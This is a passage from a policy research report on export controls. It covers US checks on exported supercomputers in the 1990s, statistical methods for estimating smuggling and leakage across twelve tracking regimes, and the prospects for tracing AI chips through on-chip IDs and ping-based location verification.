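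Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision. Returning an application blocked the export, at least temporarily. Some exporters had missed a 30-day deadline to provide more information, and some customers had cancelled. In other cases the exporter withdrew the application and sent computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Commerce had no system for recording who applied again, so nobody could be sure how many of the 79 buyers eventually got their computers.

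Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had received similar computers without a licence before the act. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61 per cent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the number was small but thought the cases showed that the notices could identify suspect buyers. However, four of the nine objections rested on the sanctions against India, which did not exist when the earlier computers were shipped, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

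### What the inspectors recorded

Commerce usually sent two agents abroad for two or three weeks, or asked commercial officers at an American embassy to make the visit. The inspector recorded the computer's serial number and location and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it. If the buyer had resold the computer, the inspector was supposed to get the new address and a contact.

The inspector also asked whether anyone could use the computer remotely and, if so, who they were and what they used it for. Other questions covered the work itself and any signs of military ownership. Unusually strict security at an ordinary commercial office could be a warning sign.

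| Destination | Computers exported, November 1997 to November 1998 | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Other countries | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

Outside China, Commerce verified just over half of the computers. Of all 286 computers it had not verified, 187 were in China, where Chinese policy or the terms China had agreed to barred inspectors from visiting them. Commerce had planned or requested visits to another 90, including three in China. Five of the remaining nine turned out not to need a visit, and exporters had cancelled the sale of two more.

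The last two were the most worrying because a distributor had apparently sold them to a military user, and Commerce had opened an investigation. Because it had not finished that check, Commerce counted the two computers as unverified and told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favourable. A favourable result meant that an inspector had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. If Commerce had included the unfinished check, it would have reported two suspected diversions among 106 computers. Even that rate would be weak evidence about the other 284, since the inspectors had not chosen their visits at random.

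In the second year, exports to tier 3 countries rose by 80 per cent to nearly 700 computers, 473 of them to China, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999). Commerce made more than 240 visits. Fewer than 230 of that year's computers had gone to countries other than China, so some of the visits must have been in China or to computers exported the year before. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 visits, though some of these were for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

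### China's conditions

Before June 1998, China refused all visits as a violation of its sovereignty. That month its trade ministry and the Commerce Department reached an arrangement that was not legally binding. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, sets out China's view of its terms:

- China did not have to agree to an American request for a check.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out any check.
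- American embassy staff could attend only at China's invitation.
- China would decide when a check took place.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

Even if China had agreed to every request, a buyer could have moved a computer in the seventh month with little fear of another check. By contrast, American officials count Javelin missiles abroad every year.

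The arrangement also did not cover the 105 computers that had reached China between the passage of the act and June 1998. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. The United States was partly responsible for this gap, because its rules did not require exporters to obtain the certificate for all such computers until February 1999.

Congress told the president in October 1999 to seek a more open system, but access remained a problem. In January 2002, a Commerce Department official testified that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

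The two governments reached another agreement in 2004. Four years later, GAO said that no agreement covered on-site reviews of certain Chinese firms that could import American semiconductor equipment without a licence, and the Commerce Department replied that it could use the 2004 agreement (Mark, *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*, 2008). That agreement is classified, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

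### Why a visit does not show what a computer does

Checking a computer's serial number on site confirms that it is where it should be, but the owner may still be using it for weapons research. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments listed weather forecasting, advanced aircraft design and simulating the effects of blasts on underground structures as uses for computers of about 20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS. A weather bureau with such a computer could run forecasts during an inspection and blast simulations afterward.

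Energy Department officials told GAO that it is easy to conceal how a computer is used. An inspector could examine its internal data, but Johnson warned that this would be costly and intrusive and would require experts. The question about remote access has the same weakness, because a military laboratory could use a computer at a university without moving it.

The government also attached conditions to licences, such as a ban on resale without permission, but relied largely on exporters to monitor compliance. Its inspectors often did not know what the conditions were. According to the Arms Control Association, they made 428 checks on all kinds of dual-use goods in countries of concern between the 2000 and 2002 fiscal years. FreightWaves reports that this was about 6 per cent of the licensed exports to those countries, and that the inspectors lacked the technical training to judge compliance.

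### Thresholds that could not keep up

The government repeatedly raised the level at which a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country needed a licence.

| Date of the change | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over these six years the threshold doubled about every 15 months, but the threshold for required visits at first stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1999 Congress tied the visit threshold to the one for advance notices, which the president could raise after reporting to Congress.

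Without that change, Commerce would have had to visit nearly every new office computer that American firms sent to China in 2004. Most new desktop computers by then ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the original threshold. Guidance from BIS, Commerce's export bureau, by that time required post-shipment reports only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS.

In 1999 the president's report to Congress found that the newly freed computers had significant military uses, including aircraft design and submarine detection, but argued that they were too widely available to control. From January 2000, military buyers in Russia and China could import computers as powerful as those used to design the Joint Strike Fighter (4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS) without a licence. The F-22, an older fighter, had needed only a 958-MTOPS machine. A threshold low enough to cover every militarily useful computer would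 therefore have covered most of the computers on the market.

Johnson criticised how the government chose the new levels. The government based the July 1999 levels on the processors that manufacturers expected to sell a year later, not on actual sales. The law did not define "widely available", and Commerce later defined "controllability" only in general terms. Without a measurable test, GAO could not determine whether the government had raised the threshold too early.

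### Could China have bought elsewhere?

Export controls do little good if the buyer can get the same computer from another country. American law calls this foreign availability, but only when the foreign computers are sold without restriction and are good enough and plentiful enough to make the controls ineffective.

In 1998 GAO found that non-American companies supplied few powerful computers to tier 3 countries. Subsidiaries of American companies, which had to obey American rules, dominated the market abroad. Two of the three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and a German company had sold only a few machines there. American exporters could not name any sale they had lost to a foreign rival in those countries, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). China, India and Russia built some computers, but in small numbers and of lower quality.

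Commerce called the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and thought foreign availability was the wrong test. It argued that tens of thousands of computers were already in use around the world and that a buyer could get one through a reseller. European governments also did not enforce American limits on re-export. Both sides may have been right, since few foreign firms made comparable computers but a Chinese buyer might still have found an American one in Europe. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

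Buyers could also connect ordinary computers into a cluster. Ten machines rated at 1,900 MTOPS each have a combined rating of 19,000, though the connections between them slow some tasks. None of the ten would have required a notice or a visit under the original act. The software to run a cluster was available on the internet, but a weapons designer would still have needed specialised programs. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already clustering less powerful computers.

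### The cost of visiting everyone

Commerce said the visits took enforcement staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper. It could not give GAO an example of another check it had missed because of the visits, or any analysis of when they would become impossible. The later backlog of 700 visits makes the warning look more reasonable, although some were pending because China had refused access.

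The visits probably took modest resources at first. Commerce's teams made five trips in the 1998 fiscal year, each with two agents for two or three weeks. That is 20 to 30 weeks of agents' time, some of which went to other checks and to explaining the rules to local businesses. The estimate leaves out embassy staff, travel costs and the division that, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Export Enforcement*, Commerce set up to supervise the work.

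The Clinton administration also objected in principle to visiting every site, regardless of the buyer's business or how often inspectors had already been there. A bank that had passed three inspections would still get a fourth if it bought another computer. But visiting only suspicious buyers can miss a diversion by a buyer that looks ordinary.

### The industry's case and the auditors' case

Computer makers argued that the controls would push customers towards foreign suppliers, which could then spend their profits on research and overtake the United States. They also said that American security depended on a strong computer industry, because the armed forces increasingly bought commercial technology.

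The sums at stake in China were small. In 2004 American firms exported $780 million of computers and components there, about 3 per cent of their worldwide total. Applications for licences to export computer equipment, technology and software to China covered goods worth only $35 million that year. These figures leave out sales that the controls may have discouraged, and manufacturers may have cared more about future growth. But given these figures and the lack of lost sales in 1998, it is hard to argue that the controls had seriously damaged the industry.

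GAO's main complaint was that the government had never worked out what it was trying to prevent. The Energy Department had studied how computers could help nuclear weapons programmes, and concluded in June 1998 that better computers would help China's most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. No comparable study existed for missiles or conventional weapons. GAO asked the Defense Department for a broader assessment, but the department said it had already "considered" national security, according to the status page for GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report.

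The auditors and the industry did agree that MTOPS was a poor measure. By early 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, had all recommended dropping it. The think tank wanted to end the controls on computer hardware because it thought no other measure would work either. Non-proliferation advocates replied that even imperfect controls were better than selling advanced technology to countries that might use it against the United States.

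### A duty still on the books

In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the rules on notices and visits. Three years later Commerce replaced MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of calculations per second, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. This updated the numbers, but a fixed threshold in the new unit would become outdated just as the old ones had.

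By then, rising thresholds had exempted most of the computers that the visit requirement originally covered, without a repeal. The section on visits was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026, and in July 2026 federal regulations still required exporters to file reports on certain computers sent to tier 3 countries, according to eCFR's *High performance computers*.

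## How do the regimes compare in cost and leakage, and how can leakage be known?

Nobody can reliably rank these regimes by leakage, because most of the figures include only detected evasion. For example, if Commerce Department officials never visited a computer exported in 1998, their files would look the same whether it was in a bank or a weapons laboratory. Costs are almost as hard to compare, because few governments publish them.

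### Seizures count policing as well as smuggling

If smugglers move 1,000 guns in a year and the police catch 5 per cent, the police make 50 seizures. If smugglers move only 600 the next year but the police catch 10 per cent, seizures rise by a fifth to 60, even though smuggling has fallen by two fifths.

Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin (2025), in *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking*, warn that seizures often reflect police presence and capacity more than the size of the market. Customs seizures of weapons and ammunition fell from 6,323 in 2022 to 4,852 in 2023. But 14 countries accounted for 80 per cent of the cases, so policy changes in a few of them could explain the fall.

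Researchers have also estimated how many guns in Peru and Honduras are illegal by applying the illegal share of seized guns to the national stock. In Honduras, 60 per cent of seized guns had never been registered there. But police don't seize guns at random, so the share among all guns is probably lower. Blue Lantern checks aren't random either, so the 27 per cent that had unfavorable results has the same bias.

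Black-market prices can indicate leakage without relying on what the police catch. If a control makes a good scarce, its illegal price should rise. According to Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues, illegal guns in Honduras can cost as little as a tenth of the legal price, which suggests they are easy to get. But prices also rise when violence increases demand, and they don't measure how many guns are sold.

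### What random inspections and test purchases can establish

Random inspection comes closest to measuring leakage. If a share p of all items is missing, the chance that n random checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 100 clean checks, inspectors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3 per cent of items are missing. After 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

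Like the nuclear inspectors' sampling formula, the rule requires a complete list, and inspectors must also be able to enter every site selected. If 5 of 100 selected sites refuse entry, the missing share in the sample alone could be 5 per cent.

A few hundred visits can be enough to estimate leakage. According to the Arms Control Association, Commerce made 428 checks on dual-use exports, compared with the nearly 7,700 shipments it had approved for countries of concern. If officials had chosen those checks at random and found no violations, they could have ruled out a violation rate above 0.7 per cent. For exports of cruise missile and drone technology, by contrast, GAO found that the government had made too few visits to determine the extent of compliance.

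Test purchases measure whether sellers would supply a forbidden buyer, but leakage also depends on how many criminals try to buy. If investigators approached 100 random sellers and 10 agreed, between about 5 and 18 per cent of all sellers would probably agree too. In 2022, GAO tried undercover to buy three radioactive sources and succeeded with two, but three attempts are far too few to give a rate. Even if the sellers had been chosen at random, the result would fit a success rate of anything from 9 to 99 per cent.

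### Discarded packs and mismatched trade figures

Researchers estimate the illicit share of a cigarette market by collecting empty packs from public places and checking which country the manufacturer made them for. The estimate doesn't depend on customs seizures. *Contrasting academic and tobacco industry estimates of illicit cigarette trade* compared this method with a survey of smokers in Warsaw in 2011.

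| Method | Share of packs not intended for Poland |
|---|---|
| Survey (400 responses) | 14.6% |
| Discarded packs collected by the researchers (754 packs) | 15.6% |
| Discarded packs collected for the tobacco industry | 22.9% |

Chance could explain the difference between the first two results, but not the gap between them and the industry's. The agreement between the first two is reassuring because their methods have different weaknesses. Smokers may hide what they buy, and a pack found on the pavement may have been a tourist's. Neither method can distinguish a smuggled pack from one that a smoker legally brought home, and both can miss a good counterfeit of a Polish pack.

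Where packs are collected also matters. *Parallel tobacco markets* (2026), by the Finnish anti-smoking group Suomen ASH, objects that the collection sites in KPMG's report are concentrated in tourist destinations and border areas. An earlier review by Gilmore, Rowell and colleagues considered KPMG's model appropriate but criticised the data used in it. KPMG's interviews missed some legal cross-border purchases, which would lead it to count some legal foreign packs as illicit.

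Comparing two countries' trade statistics works without any physical sample. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, subtracted the imports that China reported from Hong Kong from the exports that Hong Kong reported to China, product by product. The size of such a gap proves little, since clerical errors and transport can also cause one. But innocent errors should not grow with the tax on a product, and these gaps did. A tax one percentage point higher went with 3 per cent more evasion. (Fisman (2009), in *Measuring Tariff Evasion and Smuggling*, later wrote "3 percentage point", which is a much larger effect if the gap is small.)

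The pattern of gaps can also show how importers cheat. Most of the missing value came from importers relabelling goods, for example by declaring highly taxed chickens as lightly taxed turkeys. The Chinese figures then show too few chickens and too many turkeys.

Fisman has applied the method to smuggled antiques, where the exporter has a reason to lie but the American importer usually does not. The gap was widest for countries with a reputation for corruption. The OPCW could run a similar test on its 567 mismatched chemical transfers by checking whether mismatches are more common for the chemicals that weapons makers would want most. The method would still miss goods that both countries record correctly but a buyer then moves to a third country.

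### What 104 visits could prove

Commerce's visits to exported computers show how much depends on the choice of what to inspect. If the 104 favourable checks had been a random sample of the first year's 390 computers, Commerce could have excluded a diversion rate above about 2.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/104) ≈ 0.028

The true limit would have been slightly lower, because the formula assumes a very large stock and 104 is more than a quarter of 390. An exact calculation would have given a limit of nine diverted computers, or 2.3 per cent.

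But the sample was not random. Commerce checked 103 of the 199 computers outside China and only one of the 191 inside it. Even if that one computer had been chosen at random, a favourable check would rule out only leakage rates above 95 per cent.

Without assumptions about the 286 unseen computers, the diversion rate among the 390 could be anywhere from zero to 73 per cent, the rate if all 286 were diverted. GAO's breakdown includes among the 286 two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. If the distributor did sell them to a military user, the rate was at least 0.5 per cent.

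The suspicion was probably right. In 2002 the government charged Sun Microsystems with exporting two servers to a military user in Egypt through its distributor there. The number of machines and the distributor's role match GAO's account, which does not name the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's charging letter dates the export to March 1998, while the bureau's settlement announcement, *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003), dates it to December 1997. Both fall within the reporting year. Sun settled "without admitting or denying the allegations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Microsystems Fined $291,000 in Crackdown*.

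| Destination | Exported | Unseen | Lowest possible rate, if the suspicion was right | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 190 | 0% | 99% |
| Elsewhere | 199 | 96 | 1% | 48% |
| Total | 390 | 286 | 0.5% | 73% |

Removing the seven unseen computers that turned out to need no visit, or whose sale fell through, barely changes the totals. The upper limits also assume that every computer Commerce saw was in order, although a visit could not show how the buyer used it.

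Random selection alone would not have been enough, because about 51 of 104 randomly chosen computers would have been in China, which would have refused nearly all the visits. Where inspectors had access, sampling could have spared Commerce many of the visits it complained about, since 59 random visits that found no leakage would have been enough to rule out a leakage rate above 5 per cent.

### Twelve regimes side by side

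The table shows yearly running costs only. A dash marks a figure that is missing here but may exist elsewhere.

| Regime | Volume per year | Coverage | Best evidence on leakage, and its quality | Running cost | Cost per item | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gun tracing | 614,995 traces | Sales by licensed firms | At least 44 of 100 traced guns had left the recorded buyer. Weak: not a random sample, and some resales were legal | – | – | Dealers and ATF |
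| EU medicine codes | 10 billion packs | About 90% of codes cancelled | 11 confirmed cases in about five years. Weak: detected cases only | – | – | Drug companies, pharmacies, hospitals |
| EU tobacco codes | About 30 billion codes | Legal products only | 10.3% of cigarettes illicit. Disputed: industry-funded | Unknown | Unknown | Mainly manufacturers |
| Blocking of stolen phones | 71,867 thefts in London | About 10% of the world's operators | 20% or less of stolen phones reactivated. Fair: some may reconnect later | – | – | – |
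| Kimberley Process | Almost 99 million carats | Rough diamonds from 86 countries | About 97% of one country's output not legally exported. Fair, but for a country under partial embargo | – | – | – |
| US disclosure on conflict minerals | About 1,300 companies | 49% could tell whether minerals came from the region | At least 150 tonnes of coltan smuggled. A minimum | $207–609 million (forecast) | – | Companies |
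| Chemical weapons ingredients | 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 trade | About 4% of sites inspected | 70% of larger transfers mismatched. Weak: cause unknown | – | – | – |
| US cold-medicine log | About 15 million attempted purchases | 11 states in 2011 | One group with 70 false IDs, blocked once. Anecdotal | – | – | Medicine makers |
| Nuclear safeguards | Over 3,000 checks | Declared material | No known major failure under the stricter rules. Good for countable items, weak for secret sites | About $150 million | About $115,000 per location | Governments and operators |
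| US register of radioactive sources | 76,000 sources held | Categories 1 and 2 | Two of three undercover orders succeeded. Weak: tiny test, of category 3 | About $218,000, reporting only | Under $3 | Licence holders |
| US checks on exported arms | – | 88% of sensitive items in Ukraine not overdue | 158 possible violations worldwide. Weak: detected cases only | – | – | Mainly the US government |
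| US visits to exported computers | 390 computers | 27% | Between 0 and 73% diverted. Weak: most unseen | 20–30 weeks of agents' time | 1 to 1.5 days per visit | US government |

The clearest figure for set-up costs comes from conflict minerals, where companies spent about $709 million on their first reports. That sum includes both one-off work and the filing itself, so it should not be counted as a running cost.

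The table can't show running cost as a share of the item's price for any regime, because no row has both figures. That share can matter more than the cost itself. A $3 report would equal 10 per cent of the price of a $30 box of medicine but less than 0.01 per cent of the price of a $40,000 AI chip.

### Which comparisons the table supports

The most informative leakage figures come from measurements made outside the regime's own records. Geologists estimated how many diamonds the Central African Republic produced, phone makers could see which stolen phones had reconnected, and economists studying methamphetamine used street prices and hospital admissions. A regime without such outside measurements can appear to leak less than it does. Diamonds look alarming partly because someone could calculate the 97 per cent figure, and a similar estimate for medicines might show more leakage than the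 11 known cases suggest.

Reports cost far less than inspections. A licence holder can report a radioactive source in about seven minutes, whereas a nuclear inspection costs roughly $50,000. The gap per item narrows if one inspection covers many items. At $50,000 for a site with 10,000 chips, an inspection would cost $5 per chip, or about 0.01 per cent of the chip's price. But a report alone does not establish that its contents are true, so it would not give the same assurance as an inspection.

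Firms bear at least part of the cost in most of the regimes where the payer is known. Their spending doesn't appear in government budgets, so a regime can look cheaper than it is. The firms that pay sometimes also supply the evidence, as with the cold-medicine log and KPMG's cigarette estimates.

The leakage percentages would not be comparable even if each were exact, because each is a share of something different. The 10.3 per cent for cigarettes is a share of all cigarettes consumed, including counterfeits that never entered the tracking system. The figure for phones is a share of phones already stolen, and the range for computers is a share of exports.

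The table also doesn't show that pack codes work better on medicines than on cigarettes. Equally good codes could give different results because pharmacists want to reject fakes, while smokers may welcome cheap smuggled packs. High spending on nuclear safeguards may not explain why there are few known failures, since few governments have tried to build a bomb.

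## What makes AI chips easier or harder to trace than these goods?

AI chips are easier to identify and count than most of the goods above, and a chip in use can respond to a signal in a way that shows roughly where it is. But smugglers move switched-off chips, which cannot respond. A prohibited user can also access a chip remotely, without moving it.

### Stickers and silicon

Serial-number stickers on servers, like the tags on sacks of Congolese ore, can end up on the wrong goods. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the accused used a hair dryer to move stickers onto dummy servers before an American inspection (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

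A number inside the chip is much harder to move. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes an identifier called the Electronic Chip ID, which the factory writes by permanently blowing tiny fuses in the silicon. It typically records the production lot, the silicon wafer and the chip's position on that wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. A forger can spoil the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen number would require opening the package and rebuilding part of the circuit. If someone moves the chip to another board, the number goes with it.

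An industry standard has defined this identifier since 2013, so its design is well documented. Cankaya infers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, keeps a record of these identifiers. Despite the title, Cankaya writes only that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood", and would be surprised if it used neither this standard nor its own equivalent. The inference is reasonable, since a factory needs to trace defects, but it doesn't show that the record is complete or that TSMC knows which chip went into which server.

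Cankaya wants TSMC to protect the record by publishing only a short digital fingerprint calculated from the whole record. If an employee later deleted a smuggled chip from the record, the fingerprint would no longer match. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets, but like Codentify, it would miss any production that the factory never recorded.

Remote checks rely on a different identifier, a secret key stored on the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who holds the chip may be able to extract the key and use it elsewhere, much as phone thieves copy the IMEI of a working phone. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

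### Few makers, many front companies

TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A registry could therefore start with one manufacturer and a few chip designers, whereas chemical weapons inspectors have more than 5,000 sites to cover. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives similar reasons to base checks on hardware, including that few companies have large amounts of computing power and that this power is easy to measure.

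But CSIS also reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry would have recorded each front company as the lawful first holder.

Factories could also mislead the regulator. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique protects chip production well enough against tampering, and proposes that neutral outside bodies check the most important chips most thoroughly. China also makes its own AI chips, which an American registry would not cover.

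### Timing a chip's reply

AI chips need servers and a lot of power, and most are in data centres with a network connection. Satellite positioning is little use there, because the signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a signal, or "ping".

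Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur sends a ping to a chip that should be nearby. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so allowing for the trip in both directions, the reply came from at most about 500 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is in the region, unless someone has copied its key to a device there.

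A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the network may just be busy. Pings are also less useful near a border. A chip in northern Vietnam and one in southern China could be equally far from a landmark in Hanoi.

Of the goods described above, only phones can respond to such a query, and the police still rarely recovered stolen ones. The tracking now before Congress would also not disable a chip once it was located (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the proposal, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, which would be closer to the activation locks on phones.

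Chips also depend on their maker for software updates and repairs, which in theory gives the maker some control over them, but this dependence has not stopped people from using smuggled chips. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has trained models on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

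### Switched off and in a crate

Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timed replies offer little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored. Smugglers can divert chips during this period. The Justice Department alleges that servers in the Super Micro case went from the United States to Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, before a logistics firm put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

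Unlike the caesium capsule lost in Australia, a boxed chip gives off no radiation that searchers could detect. A scan might show that a crate contains electronics, but many lawful crates contain electronics too.

Chips are also small for their price. The 27 servers in the Lui case cost about $281,000 each. If each server held eight H100 chips, a common arrangement, each chip cost about $35,000, including its share of the server. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

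The high price of AI chips makes tracking more affordable, but it also means smugglers can pay for false papers, front companies and dummy servers. A small dealer in untaxed cigarettes could hardly afford to build thousands of fake products to show an inspector.

### Resale, old stock and rented chips

Like a gun, a chip can legally change hands after its first sale. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that American officials have no reliable way to know where a chip goes after it is first exported. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often set up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A registry entry naming that company would be accurate, but officials would have nobody left to question or fine.

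Old stock is less of a problem for chips than for guns, because a software update might let chips already in use answer pings. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, says Nvidia's documents show that the necessary key is already inside the processors. Smugglers would not install the update, but if honest owners did, a regulator with a list of every chip sold could see which chips never replied.

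Renting is harder to deal with because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia over the internet, while an inspection or a ping would still show the chips where they should be. American officials had the same worry about remote access to exported computers in the 1990s. Avellar therefore separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who is using it and for what. Sellers can search company records for hidden owners before a sale, and cloud firms could compare what a customer says it does with public information. These checks work only if the firm can identify who is behind a front company.

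According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that takes a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using large groups of chips that could train advanced models.

### Shifting limits and protected buyers

Performance limits for chips become outdated quickly, as they did for computers in the 1990s. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, replaced that generation with Blackwell, and by late 2026 was selling the even more advanced Vera Rubin chips.

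The rules have also both loosened and tightened. The United States reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s to China while Congress was considering tighter limits on rented computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as sending mixed signals. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, but any it sold lawfully may still be in use. An inspector who found an H200 in China could no longer assume it was smuggled, and would need its identifying number and a record of the licensed sales to check. Similar confusion in Rwanda helped coltan smugglers.

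Some buyers may have a government's protection. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui of selling servers to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times. China officially discourages purchases of American AI chips, but its authorities reportedly often ignore illegal imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. China is unlikely to let an American inspector into a data centre, since it allowed almost no visits to far less important computers in the 1990s. At best, tracking can show that chips are missing from Malaysia or Singapore, and enforcers can then act only against the firms there.

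### How many chips do smugglers move?

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are far higher than the number in known cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, though the share could be more than half.

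Researchers who count individual shipments find much less. C4ADS, an American non-profit that tracks illicit networks, found records of 56 chips worth $1.7 million that went to Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. These counts are best read as minimums, because they include only chips that the records named explicitly, and smugglers rarely put the true contents on the paperwork. Neither figure includes chips moved through shell companies, the largest route C4ADS identified.

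Prosecutions provide another rough check. The table gives the estimated number of chips in each alleged scheme, calculated by dividing the scheme's value by $35,000 per chip or, where only the number of servers is known, by assuming eight chips per server.

| Alleged scheme | Size | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case, all purchases in 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 71,000 |
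| Lui case | $300 million | 8,600 |
| Taiwanese case | 130 servers | 1,000 |

The total is about 81,000 chips, or 18 per cent of the 450,000. The true total may be lower, because newer chips cost more than $35,000 and the buyer in the Super Micro case may not have sent everything to China. Prosecutors say only that servers worth at least $510 million went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Unless other large cases are missing from the table, either the authorities have yet to find most of the smuggling or the estimate of 450,000 is too high.

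Nvidia says that the diversion found by authorities and journalists is negligible compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae. Epoch AI's estimate does not directly contradict this, since it also covers undetected smuggling. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The charges of 2026 make that claim hard to maintain, although the courts have yet to test them. The Taiwanese case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic Review. Nvidia responded to the Lui case by calling smuggling "a losing proposition" and pointing to its work with law enforcement (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*).

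### One officer for Southeast Asia

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. The region includes Malaysia and Singapore, through which Lui allegedly sent his servers. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, on every kind of controlled good. Grunewald thinks very few are routine checks on AI chips.

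Avellar blames a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar says BIS would still be short of resources. Avellar and Grunewald therefore both want private firms to do more of the checking. Under Grunewald's proposal, importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. Importers would pay these auditors and have an interest in a clean report, much like tobacco companies in the EU. BIS would have to approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to follow it. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that 6 to 14 officials could run the programme.

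Nvidia has also begun checking more of its customers. On 30 November 2026 it said that some overseas cloud firms specialising in AI would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Commerce Department can use the results in its audits, but Nvidia still runs the system. Like a cigarette maker, Nvidia has already been paid by the time its product is diverted, though it now risks tougher laws if too many chips are diverted.

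### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

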